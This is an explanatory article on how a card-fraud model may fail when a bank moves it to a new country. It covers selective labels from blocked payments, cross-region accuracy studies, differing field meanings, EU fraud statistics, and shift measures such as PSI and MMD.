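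Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles counteracted this. A Gaussian process on top of the encoder roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud changed the satellite encoders' outputs less than those of the other encoders, although the satellite encoders lost just as much useful information. Such outputs give a classifier, or an ensemble of classifiers on the same encoder, little sign that the image is unusual. A bank could have the same problem if all its fraud models relied on one shared summary of a customer's history.

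The cloud was simulated, so that test didn't move a model between places. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) comes closer. Its models estimate a wealth index from satellite images of urban and rural areas. Intervals calibrated on only one type of area failed to reach their intended coverage on the other. The larger rural dataset didn't help, and the intervals were also short. They were based on past errors, not on disagreement between models, so we can infer little about ensembles from this result. None of these studies moved a fraud model between countries.

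### Alarms about harmless changes

An uncertainty estimate can also rise when the model is doing well. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested alarms for TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, in *When to Trust a PFN*. One alarm went off when the entropy of the predictions in a batch of 128 cases passed a threshold that about 5% of home batches would exceed. This entropy measures total uncertainty, not disagreement.

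Nguyen and colleagues also built their own alarm. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its earlier predictions on the new batch while still predicting some labelled home cases correctly. If the model can easily do both, the new batch probably differs from the home data. The table shows how often each alarm went off after a shift on the seven ordinary tabular datasets, using TabPFN for their alarm.

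| Dataset | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Entropy alarm | Alarm by Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 39% | 92% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 39% | 100% |
| Census income | −3.1 | 50% | 2% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 98% |
| Heart disease, different hospitals | −15.6 | 77% | 71% |
| Forest cover | −83.5 | 100% | 100% |

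Both alarms usually detected the two large losses of accuracy, but both also gave false alarms. The entropy alarm went off for every batch of the adult-income data, where accuracy had improved. The new alarm stayed silent there but went off for nearly every batch in three other harmless cases. Nguyen and colleagues explain that no alarm based on inputs alone can avoid this, because a shift reduces accuracy only if it brings more cases of the kinds the model gets wrong, and nobody can tell which kinds those are without labels. Their method is not meant to cover pure label shift or concept shift, so even if the alarm stayed silent, the bank couldn't rule out the changes in fraud it should worry about most.

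### Blocked payments leave a gap in the home data

So far the home data have been treated as a fair sample of the home region. In card fraud they often aren't, because, as Tax and colleagues pointed out, nobody disputes a payment that the bank has blocked. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart patients, defines labels as selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes become known, so that the known outcomes come from a non-random part of the population. It credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with introducing this general problem to machine learning. Medical researchers had known a version of it since at least 1983 as verification bias, which occurs when only the patients doctors select for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis.

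Suppose the bank starts to block every payment at the gift-card shops in A from the risky devices, which make a tenth of the payments there and have a fraud rate of 91%, against 1% for the rest. Of the next 20,000 gift-card payments, the bank gets labels only for the 18,000 it approves, and about 180 of these are frauds. If its engineers retrain the models on these labels without the device as an input, every model will estimate a fraud rate of about 1% for gift-card payments, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. The models agree and the standard error is small, but the fraud rate among all attempted gift-card payments is still 10%. If the new models replace the old one, the bank will approve the payments it used to block.

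Including the device avoids this mistake but doesn't supply the missing data. The new labels include no payments from risky devices, so the models have to extrapolate, as they do for wallet top-ups. The bank can collect millions more payments under the same rule without observing any of the missing outcomes. In Young's terms, the uncertainty about blocked payments is mechanism-reducible, even though such payments occur in the home region every day.

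Repeated retraining can leave the gap in the data unfilled. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a simple case in which every model in use accepts only one of two kinds of case. The decision-maker never sees an outcome for the other kind, so the data can't show whether the rejections were right.

Statisticians can recover the missing outcomes under certain assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that the decision depends on nothing relevant outside the recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. In a fraud department, an automatic blocking rule uses only recorded features, but it violates the second assumption because it gives some kinds of payment no chance of acceptance. A human investigator may approve a few payments of every kind, but can violate the first assumption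 by relying on, for example, a phone call whose content isn't recorded.

*Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues compared lenient and strict decision-makers. If a lenient and a strict investigator receive similar payments, the lenient one's extra approvals reveal some of the outcomes that the strict one never sees. This doesn't help with payments that every investigator blocks. Lenders have long tried to use the records of accepted applicants to infer how rejected ones would have repaid, but Crook and Banasik's 2004 tests found that the necessary assumption held only under narrow conditions.

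The direct remedy is to let some of the blocked payments through and see whether they are fraudulent. If the bank allowed a random 1% of the 2,000 payments from risky devices, it would get 20 labels, enough to estimate the fraud rate with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. About 18 of the 20 payments would be frauds that the bank has to pay for.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses random audits of this kind as the basis for deciding which payments a fraud model may handle automatically. Deng also proves that good past audits are not enough on their own. For any group of payments that a bank approves or blocks automatically and doesn't yet have labels for, the bank's records so far could be the same whether every current decision in the group is right or every one is wrong. To rule out the second case, the bank has to assume something about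 how fast the risk can change, so Deng has it state a maximum rate in advance and add a larger safety margin the older the audits are.

Deng's evaluation used simulated audits on public datasets, so it doesn't show how well a bank could choose that rate. The proof concerns changes over time, but the same reasoning applies to a change of country. Audits in A can fill the gap that blocking leaves in A's data, but the bank can use them to judge the risk in B only if it assumes some limit on how far the two countries differ.

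## How much accuracy models have lost when moved between regions

Researchers have tested many models on populations other than the ones they were trained on, and the results suggest roughly how much accuracy the invented bank's model could lose in country B. Most of these studies report AUC, and a "point" below means 0.01 of AUC. A fall of several points doesn't prove that a model is wrong about the new region, because the cases there may be harder for any model to tell apart.

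### A harder population or a wrong model

Suppose the bank's model has an AUC of 0.90 in A and 0.82 in B. The bank then trains a second model on payments from B, which reaches 0.84 on held-out payments from B. Since even this local model scores 6 points below the result in A, about 6 of the 8 lost points come from B's payments being harder to classify. The other 2 come from using A's model instead of a local one.

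AUC can differ greatly between two countries even if a model's probabilities are correct in both. In the earlier example of covariate shift, gift-card shops received 0.5% of payments in A and 4.5% in B. In both countries, the fraud rate was 10% for gift-card payments and 0.05% for all others. A model that assigns each payment the fraud rate of its group has an AUC of 0.75 in A, where half the frauds are among the other payments, which all get the same score. In B, nine frauds in ten are gift-card payments, and the AUC is 0.93. If a bank moved this model from B to A, its AUC would fall by 0.18, although every probability would still be correct.

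Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, use two benchmarks to separate the causes of lost accuracy. The first is the AUC the moved model would have in the new population if its probabilities were right. They calculate it by drawing artificial outcomes from the model's probabilities for the new cases. For the second, they refit the model's coefficients to the new data.

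In one simulation, the new patients were more alike than the old ones, but the predictor had the same effect. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and both benchmarks were also about 0.88, so the whole loss came from the change in population. In another, the new patients were more varied, but the predictor's true coefficient was 2 instead of 3. The AUC stayed at 0.92, while the benchmark from artificial outcomes was 0.96, which showed that the model was wrong. Refitting couldn't show this, because the model had only one predictor and a smaller positive coefficient leaves the order of the patients unchanged. But the predicted probabilities were wrong, so a patient with a true risk of 88% could get a score of 95%.

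Nieboer and colleagues also tried a statistical test that shuffles patients between the two datasets and gives a single result. Depending on the sample size, the test indicated a problem in 18% to 39% of the simulations where the model was right, but in only 1% to 3% of those where the model was wrong.

They then tested a model that predicts death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. Its AUC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied its training data. The AUC was higher in eight of 14 other sets of patients and lower in the other six. The table splits the change in AUC for five of the 14 sets.

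| Patient dataset | AUC of moved model | AUC after refitting | Change due to the population, points | Loss due to the move, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.68 | −3 | 0 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.66 | −5 | 2 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.73 | +2 | 4 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.79 | +8 | 7 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.85 | +14 | 0 |

The largest loss due to the move, 7 points, occurred in a dataset where the AUC was slightly higher than in the development data, so looking only for a fall in AUC would not have revealed it. Refitting gained 2.4 points on average across all 14 datasets. That figure is probably a little too high, because Nieboer and colleagues tested the refitted models on the same patients they had used to refit them.

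### When the local model is too weak

The comparison works only if the local model is about as good as a model for that region can be. If it was trained on too little data, the loss caused by the move looks smaller than it is. Suppose the bank's local model reached 0.84 after training on 10,000 payments from B, which contain about 50 frauds, and would have reached 0.87 with ten times as many payments. Measured against 0.87, the harder population accounts for 3 of the 8 points lost and the move for 5. A local model trained on still fewer frauds might reach only 0.80, and A's model would then look like the better choice even if fraud in B followed quite different patterns.

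The effect can be large. In *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data*, Zheng, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect money laundering in simulated bank transfers, using 5% of each country's transactions. For China, that sample included about 48 laundering transactions, close to the 50 frauds in the bank's example. A small neural network trained only on China's data missed 21% of the laundering there and had an AUPRC of 0.32. The same kind of network trained on data from all the countries missed 5% of the laundering in China and had an AUPRC of 0.40 there.

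The bank also needs enough frauds in its test data to measure the gap. With 50 frauds among 10,000 test payments, an AUC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.037 by the usual approximation, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.89. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the bank would need about 670 frauds, or some 130,000 labelled payments at B's fraud rate. It would need fewer if it scored the same payments with both models, because much of the sampling error would cancel when it compared their AUCs.

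### Card payments and money laundering

Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, used real online card payments in two countries, supplied by a major French bank. Within each country, they trained models on three quarters of the payments from 2018 and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the payments from 2020. They did not run the test the invented bank needs, which is to apply a model from one country to payments in the other, so their results only show how accuracy changed over time. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a program for boosted trees.

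| Measure | Smaller country, 2018 | Smaller country, 2020 | Larger country, 2018 | Larger country, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.900 | 0.665 | 0.935 | 0.755 |
| AUPRC | 0.187 | 0.003 | 0.348 | 0.027 |
| Share of frauds caught | 21.5% | 0.7% | 17.2% | 0.5% |

For the last row, Thimonier and colleagues flagged the highest-scoring payments, exactly as many as there were frauds, which makes precision equal to recall. Only one in 200 of these payments, the ones a fraud team would act on, was a fraud, even though an AUC of 0.755 suggests a model that still works moderately well. The invented bank should therefore compare how many frauds A's model catches in B at the number of alerts its investigators can handle, as well as the AUC.

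It isn't clear how much of this fall came from fraudsters changing their methods, because the pandemic had also changed how people shop online, and the payments from 2018 and 2020 came from two separate datasets that Thimonier and colleagues merged. They trained no model on the 2020 payments, so we can't tell how well a model trained on them would have done. Methods that learn only what legitimate payments look like lost less. One of them, ECOD, had an AUC of 0.62 in the smaller country in both years, but this was still below LightGBM's 0.665 after its fall.

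Falls of 18 and 23 points within a country are larger than most of the losses between countries described below. If the bank compares its model's AUC in A at launch with the AUC in B today, it will mix the effect of the model's age with the effect of the move. It should score payments from the same months in both countries.

Zheng and colleagues left one country out of training at a time and then tested their main model there. The model is a graph neural network, which uses the links between accounts as well as the details of each transfer. Each country trains the model on its own data and shares the parameters and statistical summaries of its cross-border transfers, but not the transactions.

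| Country left out | AUC, with / without the country | AUPRC, with / without | Laundering missed, with / without | False-alarm rate, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.983 / 0.979 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 5.3% / 9.3% | 5.1% / 5.0% |
| Germany | 0.979 / 0.979 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 4.2% / 5.1% | 7.2% / 6.8% |
| China | 0.976 / 0.973 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 3.3% / 5.2% | 7.1% / 6.4% |

Detection held up well, apart from the rise in missed cases in the United States, by far the largest market. In China, part of the rise in missed cases probably comes from a slightly stricter threshold, since false alarms fell. Zheng and colleagues conclude that their model captures laundering patterns that hold across countries. This is unsurprising, because a single IBM simulator generated every country's transactions, creating the laundering from written scenarios. Zheng and colleagues also copied each transfer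 between two countries into both countries' data, so some of the left-out country's transactions may have stayed in the training data.

Preprocessing can also cause errors when the region changes, as their data show. Programs often rescale amounts so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The largest transfer is about 8.0 billion in Germany and 2.1 billion in France, so if each country rescales its own data, the same transfer gets a value almost four times as high in France. In a test on all countries together, separate rescaling raised the share of laundering missed from 0.4% to 1.9% for logistic regression and from 7.1% to 8.6% for a neural network that shared parameters across countries. The bank can avoid this by applying A's scaling constants to the payments in B.

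### Childhood anaemia in 16 countries

Medical researchers have more experience with actually moving models between regions. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) predicted anaemia in 68,856 young children using surveys from 16 countries. The features included the child's age and growth, recent illnesses, the mother's education, household wealth and altitude. They trained four kinds of model on each country's own data, then again on the other 15 countries combined. The table gives the AUC in six countries for logistic regression and TabPFN, the pretrained network for tabular data.

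| Country | TabPFN, local | TabPFN, moved | Logistic regression, local | Logistic regression, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 0.757 | 0.650 | 0.721 | 0.634 |
| Jordan | 0.683 | 0.601 | 0.676 | 0.613 |
| Bolivia | 0.712 | 0.638 | 0.677 | 0.495 |
| Guatemala | 0.730 | 0.690 | 0.712 | 0.678 |
| Haiti | 0.665 | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.645 |
| Liberia | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.529 | 0.594 |

TabPFN lost an average of 5.3 points across twelve of the countries. The loss due to the move itself is probably larger, because the moved models had far more training data than the local ones. The pooled data from 15 countries contain at least 58,000 children, while most countries have between 2,000 and 5,000 of their own. In Congo, Guatemala and Mali, the local models were still improving at the largest training size that Brima and colleagues tried.

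A weak local model can make an imported one look good, as happened in Liberia. Logistic regression trained on Liberian children was barely better than chance, so the imported version beat it by 6.5 points. But the best of the four local models in Liberia, which used boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.608, higher than any imported model there. The bank should compare A's model with the best local model it can build, even if the two are of different types.

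In Bolivia, the imported logistic regression did no better than chance, while the other three imported models had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.66. Altitude may be the reason, because much of Bolivia's population lives unusually high up and a linear model extends the effect of altitude without limit. Tree-based models don't extrapolate this way, so they would be safer here.

Some of the losses may be due more to features missing from the questionnaires than to differences in anaemia between countries. Armenia, Jordan and Bolivia, where TabPFN lost 7 to 11 points, are the three countries in which every child's record lacked at least one feature. Brima and colleagues filled the gaps with typical values from the training data, so when a model was moved, those values came from other countries. The bank would have the same problem if card issuers in B didn't report a field that A's model uses.

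Brima and colleagues also trained models on one country at a time and tested them on each of the others, which is closer to the bank's plan. Most of the 240 pairs had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.72, and the worst were around 0.40. Models from Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti and Bolivia did comparatively well elsewhere, and those from Armenia and Jordan did badly. A good result in one direction didn't guarantee a good one in the other, so if a model from B had worked well in A, the bank would learn little from that about moving A's model to B. Some countries were hard to predict wherever the model came from, as one would expect if their populations are harder to predict.

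### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Some models lose no AUC when they are moved to another region. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* describes a model that researchers moved from Kaiser Permanente's Southern California region to its Northwest region. Its average AUC was 0.701 in California and 0.713 in the Northwest. The two regions belong to the same health-care organisation and probably keep similar records, which makes this an easy move. The AUC changed much more, to 0.854 in California and 0.850 in the Northwest, when the researchers instead compared selected patients who had attacks with selected controls.

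An unchanged AUC does not show that a model's probabilities are still accurate. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested older risk models on 17,852 people in Norway's HUNT health study. A model from Framingham, Massachusetts, had an AUC of about 0.79 and ranked people roughly as well as new models developed on the Norwegian data. But it overstated their risk, as did the other five external models. By a standard measure that weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones, acting on its predictions for people with high scores was worse than treating nobody. A simple recalibration brought the Framingham model close to the best of the new models.

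*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) reports the same problem for a lung inflammation that can follow radiotherapy. The AUC was 0.708 among the original patients and 0.718 in an outside group where the condition was less common. The true odds in the outside group were about a third of the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had a risk of about 26%. Label shift would produce roughly this pattern, since multiplying the predicted odds by a single factor corrects most of the error. The outside group had only 100 patients, and the 95% interval for its AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.83, so a considerable loss in ranking could have gone undetected.

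Credit models can likewise keep their ranking accuracy while their predicted probabilities get worse. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that models ranked borrowers from another segment or a later period at least as well as borrowers from the segment and period they were trained on, although their AUC was never above 0.66. In the later period, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome grew by about 0.048. The paper attributes this increase to a changed default rate and doesn't treat it as evidence that borrowers' behaviour had changed.

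An error of this kind could cost the invented bank more than losing a few points of AUC would. Suppose again that approving a fraud costs 100 euros and declining an honest payment costs 5. Under pure label shift, the AUC of A's model is unchanged in B, but a payment it scores at 2% has a true risk of about 9%. The bank would approve the payment at an expected cost of 9.30 euros, when the expected cost of declining it would be 4.50.

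### Averages that hide one bad country

Studies of many countries often summarise the losses in one average. Mullick, Nourin and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia*, report an average change of only −0.6 points when they left each of five countries out of training in turn. Their model predicts which women a survey selected for its questions about domestic violence, not whether they experienced violence. Interviewers choose at most one woman per household, so the number of eligible women in the household is already a strong predictor. The last column of the table gives the AUC of a local model that uses only such facts about the sampling design.

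| Country | Share of all women in the data | Local model | Moved model | Local model, sampling design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 91% | 0.920 | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| Afghanistan | 4% | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.875 |
| Pakistan | 2% | 0.610 | 0.622 | 0.627 |
| Nepal | 2% | 0.633 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Myanmar | 2% | 0.643 | 0.667 | 0.677 |

India lost 8.2 points, and the other four countries gained up to 2.4. Weighted by the number of women, the average change would be about −7.4 points. The gains are less impressive than they look, because in those four countries the full local model did worse than a simpler local model that used only the sampling design. The full local model had probably learned chance patterns in its smaller training sets, so the moved model could beat it without being good. In all five countries, the moved model ranked women less well than the simpler local model did.

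Mullick and colleagues acknowledge that the additional information about the women doesn't reliably help in a new country. The bank could similarly compare A's model with a simple rule for B, such as one based on transaction amount and merchant type. If A's model doesn't perform better than that rule, a small fall in AUC doesn't justify using it.

Losses were larger in *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to AI in 24 countries. Local models had an average AUC of 0.731, and models trained without the country in question averaged 0.654, a loss of 7.7 points. The loss again varied widely between countries. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the moved models had AUCs below 0.55, so they were almost useless. Attitudes may depend more on national circumstances than anaemia does, and it is hard to say whether card fraud is more like attitudes or anaemia in this respect.

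In *GENDIS* (2026), researchers trained programs to classify YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria. For each country, they trained the programs on that country's comments, on comments from all three countries, and on comments from the other two. In every country, the main classifier's scores in the first two cases were within two points of each other, and its score in the third was far worse. Adding foreign comments made almost no difference, so a lack of training data can't easily explain the loss. The bank could make the same comparison by training one model on payments from B alone and another on payments from both countries.

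Even a careful comparison provides little evidence when the samples are very small. *Contextual Geospatial Features for Identifying Informal Environmental-Health Hazards Undetectable from Satellites* (2026) describes models for finding places where people informally recycle lead batteries. When moved between Bangladesh and India, the models had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67, which the researchers treat as more of a curiosity than a test of readiness. Models trained on 78 cases from Bangladesh typically scored 53 known sites in India three to four times as high as random urban places. The researchers had only seven known sites in Kenya, and the best model scored two of them above its threshold.

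### Surveys, simulators and live systems

Surveys are well suited to measuring how much the relation between features and outcomes differs between countries. They use similar questions everywhere, and whether researchers learn an outcome, such as a child's blood count, doesn't depend on what a model predicted. Card fraud is harder to study because fraudsters change their behavior to escape detection, and blocking a payment can prevent researchers from learning whether it was fraudulent.

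A simulator lets researchers change one thing at a time. Because Nieboer and colleagues had set the true coefficients themselves, they could show that a model may be wrong even when its AUC is stable. The size of a loss in a simulation is much less informative, since it depends on which differences the programmers thought to include. The money-laundering results would be more informative if the simulated criminals used different methods in different countries.

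A live system faces real fraudsters, late chargebacks and missing fields all at once, but its decisions distort the measurement. For example, the model that uses only whether a payment goes to a gift-card shop has an AUC of 0.93 in B. If the bank blocks all gift-card payments, it gets labels only for the others, which all have the same score, so the measured AUC drops to 0.5 even though the model is as good as before. Blocking only the riskiest payments distorts the AUC in the same way, but less. The bank can correct for this by letting through a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise block and counting each of them a hundred times.

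All the studies described here scored cases from existing records, and none followed a model while it was used to make decisions in a new region. None of them applied a card-fraud model from one country to another country's payments and compared it with a well-trained local model. The bank will have to make that comparison itself, and it can't start until enough chargebacks have arrived from B.

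## Comparing the two regions before labels arrive

During its first weeks in country B, the bank has many payments to examine but few reliable fraud labels, because most chargebacks haven't arrived yet. It can already check whether each field means the same thing in both countries, and compare B's payments with A's. These comparisons can reveal covariate shift and gaps in the home data, but not concept shift, which is a difference in outcomes among payments that look the same.

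### Fields with the same name and different meanings

An "amount" can be what the customer paid or what the merchant received, and the two may be in different currencies. *TransXion* (2026), a synthetic dataset for research on money laundering, stores both amounts, each with its currency. Suppose A uses the euro and B uses a currency worth 4 cents. If the bank passes B's amounts to A's model without converting them to euros, a lunch for 500 units, worth 20 euros, looks like a 500-euro purchase.

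Converting the amounts to euros solves only part of the problem. If people in B have lower incomes, a 200-euro payment may be among the largest 1% there but ordinary in A. The euro amount is the better feature if thieves care about the resale value of the goods, while the payment's rank among local payments is better if fraud stands out because customers rarely spend so much. The bank can train a version of the model with each feature, but it won't know which works better in B until it has labels from there.

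Missing values need the same attention. In A, payments might lack a device record only when a customer orders by phone. Phone orders are risky, so the model would have learned to treat a missing device record as a warning. If a large card issuer in B never sends device data, all its customers will then look risky.

The same purchase may also reach the bank as a card payment in one country but not in the other. According to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), cards accounted for about 75% of non-cash payments in Cyprus in the second half of 2025, the largest share in the euro area. Latvia had the largest share of credit transfers, at 36%, and Germany the largest share of direct debits, at 31%.

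Even among card payments, the fraud rate depends heavily on the share made online. About 30% of card payments in Cyprus were online, and these produced 96% of the card fraud cases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), which reports central-bank data for the same half-year. An online payment was therefore about 56 times as likely to be fraudulent as one at a shop terminal. In the euro area, only 19% of card payments were remote. With that share and the same fraud rate for each type of payment, Cyprus's overall card fraud rate would have been about a third lower.

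Authentication rules can change how a field relates to fraud risk. Under EU law, banks must often apply strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and possession of a phone. In Cyprus, the fraud rate for card payments, by number, was almost four times as high without strong authentication as with it. But the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the ECB and the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, found that authenticated credit transfers had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. This is probably because banks tend to authenticate riskier or larger transfers. If banks in A authenticate most card payments and banks in B only suspicious ones, an authenticated payment could be safer than average in A and riskier than average in B.

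### What each country counts as fraud

The two regions may define fraud differently in their labels. In Cyprus, 97% of fraudulent card payments were unauthorised, which usually means that someone misused stolen card details. In 70% of fraudulent credit transfers, a criminal had tricked the customer into making the payment. If B's records label card payments that customers were tricked into approving as fraud and A's don't, the bank will test A's model on a kind of fraud it wasn't trained to detect.

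Reporting rules also affect how much fraud is recorded. Thirteen countries reported no direct-debit fraud for 2024. The EBA and ECB note that providers don't have to investigate whether a refund within eight weeks was due to fraud, so many cases may go unreported. The incentive to report card fraud probably also varies by country, because customers bear as little as 12% of the losses in some and more than 87% in others.

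The bank also has to decide whose payments to count. Official card figures can cover payments made worldwide with cards issued in a country, or payments that merchants in that country accept from cards issued anywhere. The table uses the first definition, which suits a bank that issues cards. It shows the share of card payments that were fraudulent in 2024, the latest year with comparable figures for each country.

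| Country | Fraud rate by value | Fraud rate by number of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.013% | 0.004% |
| Portugal | 0.018% | 0.019% |
| Germany | 0.022% | 0.010% |
| Spain | 0.038% | 0.022% |
| Hungary | 0.052% | 0.010% |
| France | 0.057% | 0.034% |
| EU total | 0.033% | 0.015% |

France's rate is 4.4 times Poland's by value and 8.5 times by number, so the fivefold difference between the invented countries is realistic. However, both invented rates are higher than any in the table. Whether a country is above the EU average can also depend on the measure. Hungary is above it by value but below it by number, and Portugal is the other way round.

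Some of these differences may come from where people's payments go. Across the countries in the report, the card fraud rate by value was more than seven times as high for cross-border payments as for domestic ones. For payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), it was 17 times as high. Cross-border payments accounted for around 70% of card fraud.

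A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If about a quarter of card spending crosses a border, an overall rate of 0.033% implies a domestic rate of about 0.013% and a cross-border rate of about 0.092%. With these two rates, a country without cross-border payments would have Poland's overall rate, and a country where 55% of spending crossed a border would have France's. Poland and France may not actually differ in this way, but the possibility means that national totals can't show whether a difference is covariate shift, concept shift or a mixture.

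The differences can change quickly. In the second half of 2025, the value of fraudulent card payments rose by about 20% year on year in Cyprus and fell slightly in the euro area. For the first half of the year, Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that fraud in Cyprus was about 24 times as likely in cross-border card payments as in domestic ones. For the second half, the newspaper reports about 15 times as many cross-border card frauds as domestic ones. The drop from 24 to 15 isn't evidence of a decline, because the first figure compares rates and the second compares counts.

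The bank can use an official rate as a rough first guess for B, but with caution. Providers later correct their reports, so the EBA and ECB warn against comparing figures from different editions. They also say that Lithuania's current card figures are too high because of reporting errors.

### When preprocessing creates the shift

Before comparing any distributions, the bank should check that its own software hasn't made the regions look different. In the rescaling test described earlier, Zheng and colleagues compared separate scaling within each country with common scaling, which uses one minimum and maximum for all countries.

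Common scaling improved both the AUPRC and the share of laundering detected for four of the five kinds of model, though the AUPRC of the paper's own graph network rose only from 0.605 to 0.611. The fifth, the random forest, missed less of the laundering (39.2% instead of 50.8%), but its AUPRC fell from 0.662 to 0.622. The country results help explain this.

| Country | Random forest AUPRC, separate / common scaling | Laundering missed, separate / common scaling |
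|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.750 / 0.645 | 39.6% / 35.1% |
| France | 0.727 / 0.571 | 38.2% / 40.2% |
| China | 0.705 / 0.592 | 43.9% / 41.2% |
| Germany | 0.410 / 0.596 | 75.9% / 40.1% |
| Smaller countries combined | 0.654 / 0.795 | 73.4% / 35.4% |

Germany has the largest transfer in the dataset, so its rescaled amounts are the same under both methods. Amounts in the smaller countries hardly change either, because their largest transfer is nearly as big. In the other five countries, separate scaling makes the rescaled amounts about four times as large. Those five countries supply about four fifths of the transactions, and a decision tree splits transfers at fixed cut-offs, so the cut-offs probably suited them and not Germany. It is less clear why the forest ranked transfers in these five countries better with separate scaling. Zheng and colleagues hesitate to draw a conclusion from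 the forest alone.

They also tried a simpler method, scaling every country's data with the minimum and maximum from one country. Their graph network did slightly better with these constants than with the overall minimum and maximum, missing 5.5% of the laundering instead of 6.0%. This supports the earlier advice to use A's scaling constants in B. Some payments in B will then have scaled values above 1. The bank should count these values before capping them at 1, because they lie outside the range of A's training data.

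### Comparing payments one feature at a time

Once the fields match, the bank can compare their distributions. Credit-risk teams often use the population stability index. For each category with share a in A and share b in B, they calculate (b − a) ln(b/a) and add up the results. For a numerical feature such as the amount, they first divide the values into ranges.

Take the earlier example of covariate shift, in which gift-card shops receive 0.5% of payments in A and 4.5% in B. The index for two categories, gift-card shops and everything else, is

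0.04 × ln(4.5/0.5) + (−0.04) × ln(95.5/99.5) ≈ 0.09.

In that example, this change alone raised the fraud rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, even though the index was below 0.1, which a common rule of thumb treats as negligible. The index depends on how much each category's share of payments changed, but fraud can be concentrated in a category with few payments. The bank should therefore also multiply each category's change in share by its fraud rate in A. If gift cards have the same fraud rate in B, their larger share adds 0.04 × 10%, or 0.4 percentage points, to the overall fraud rate.

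Wallet top-ups have a share of zero in A, which makes the index infinite. Software often avoids this by adding a small constant to every share, but that can hide the kind of gap the bank most needs to find.

For numerical features, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of payments in A and 48% in B are below 30 euros, and no other amount gives a larger gap, the test statistic is 0.12. With a million payments from each country, a gap of only about 0.002 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so almost every feature will show a significant difference. The size of the gap is therefore more useful than the p-value. The bank can judge it against the gap between two months in A, which shows how much the distribution changes without a move.

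These comparisons miss changes in how features combine. Large payments and night-time payments might be equally common in both countries, but in B the large payments might happen mostly at night. The distance for each feature would then be zero.

### Training a classifier to tell the regions apart

A region classifier can find changes in combinations of features. The bank takes, say, 10,000 payments from each country and replaces the fraud label with the country. It splits the payments into two halves, keeping each card's payments together, then trains a classifier on one half to predict the country and tests it on the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell the countries apart, and an AUC of 1 means it always can.

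If the classifier uses only the distinction between gift-card shops and other merchants, its AUC in the example is 0.52. When one payment is drawn at random from each country, only the payment from B is a gift-card purchase in 4.5% of pairs, and only the one from A is in 0.5%. The other 95% are ties, which count as half. With 5,000 test payments per country, the standard error is about 0.0015, so the difference from 0.5 is real. But someone who read 0.52 as "almost the same" would overlook the fivefold rise in fraud.

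A high AUC can be just as misleading. If the data include a currency code, the AUC will be 1.00 even if people in both countries behave identically. The bank should remove such fields and retrain the classifier. If the AUC falls to 0.71, and then to 0.58 after the bank also removes merchant type, merchant type explains much of the remaining difference.

The classifier's probabilities also indicate how much more common a kind of payment is in B than in A. With equal samples from both countries, the classifier should give a gift-card payment a 90% probability of coming from B, because 4.5/(4.5 + 0.5) = 0.9. Those odds of 9 to 1 mean that such payments are nine times as common in B. A payment with a probability of 99.9% belongs to a kind about a thousand times as common there, so A probably provides little evidence about it.

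### Kernel distance and gaps in coverage

Kernel distance, also called maximum mean discrepancy, doesn't require a trained classifier. The bank chooses a kernel k, a function that gives two payments a similarity from 0 to 1, and calculates

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b),

where a and a′ are payments from A, and b and b′ are payments from B. If the regions have the same distribution, payments are as similar across the border as within each country, and the result is close to zero. With a kernel that is 1 for two payments in the same merchant category and 0 otherwise, the gift-card example gives 0.990 + 0.914 − 2 × 0.950, or 0.0032 before rounding. To see whether chance could explain such a value, the bank shuffles the country labels many times and recalculates it.

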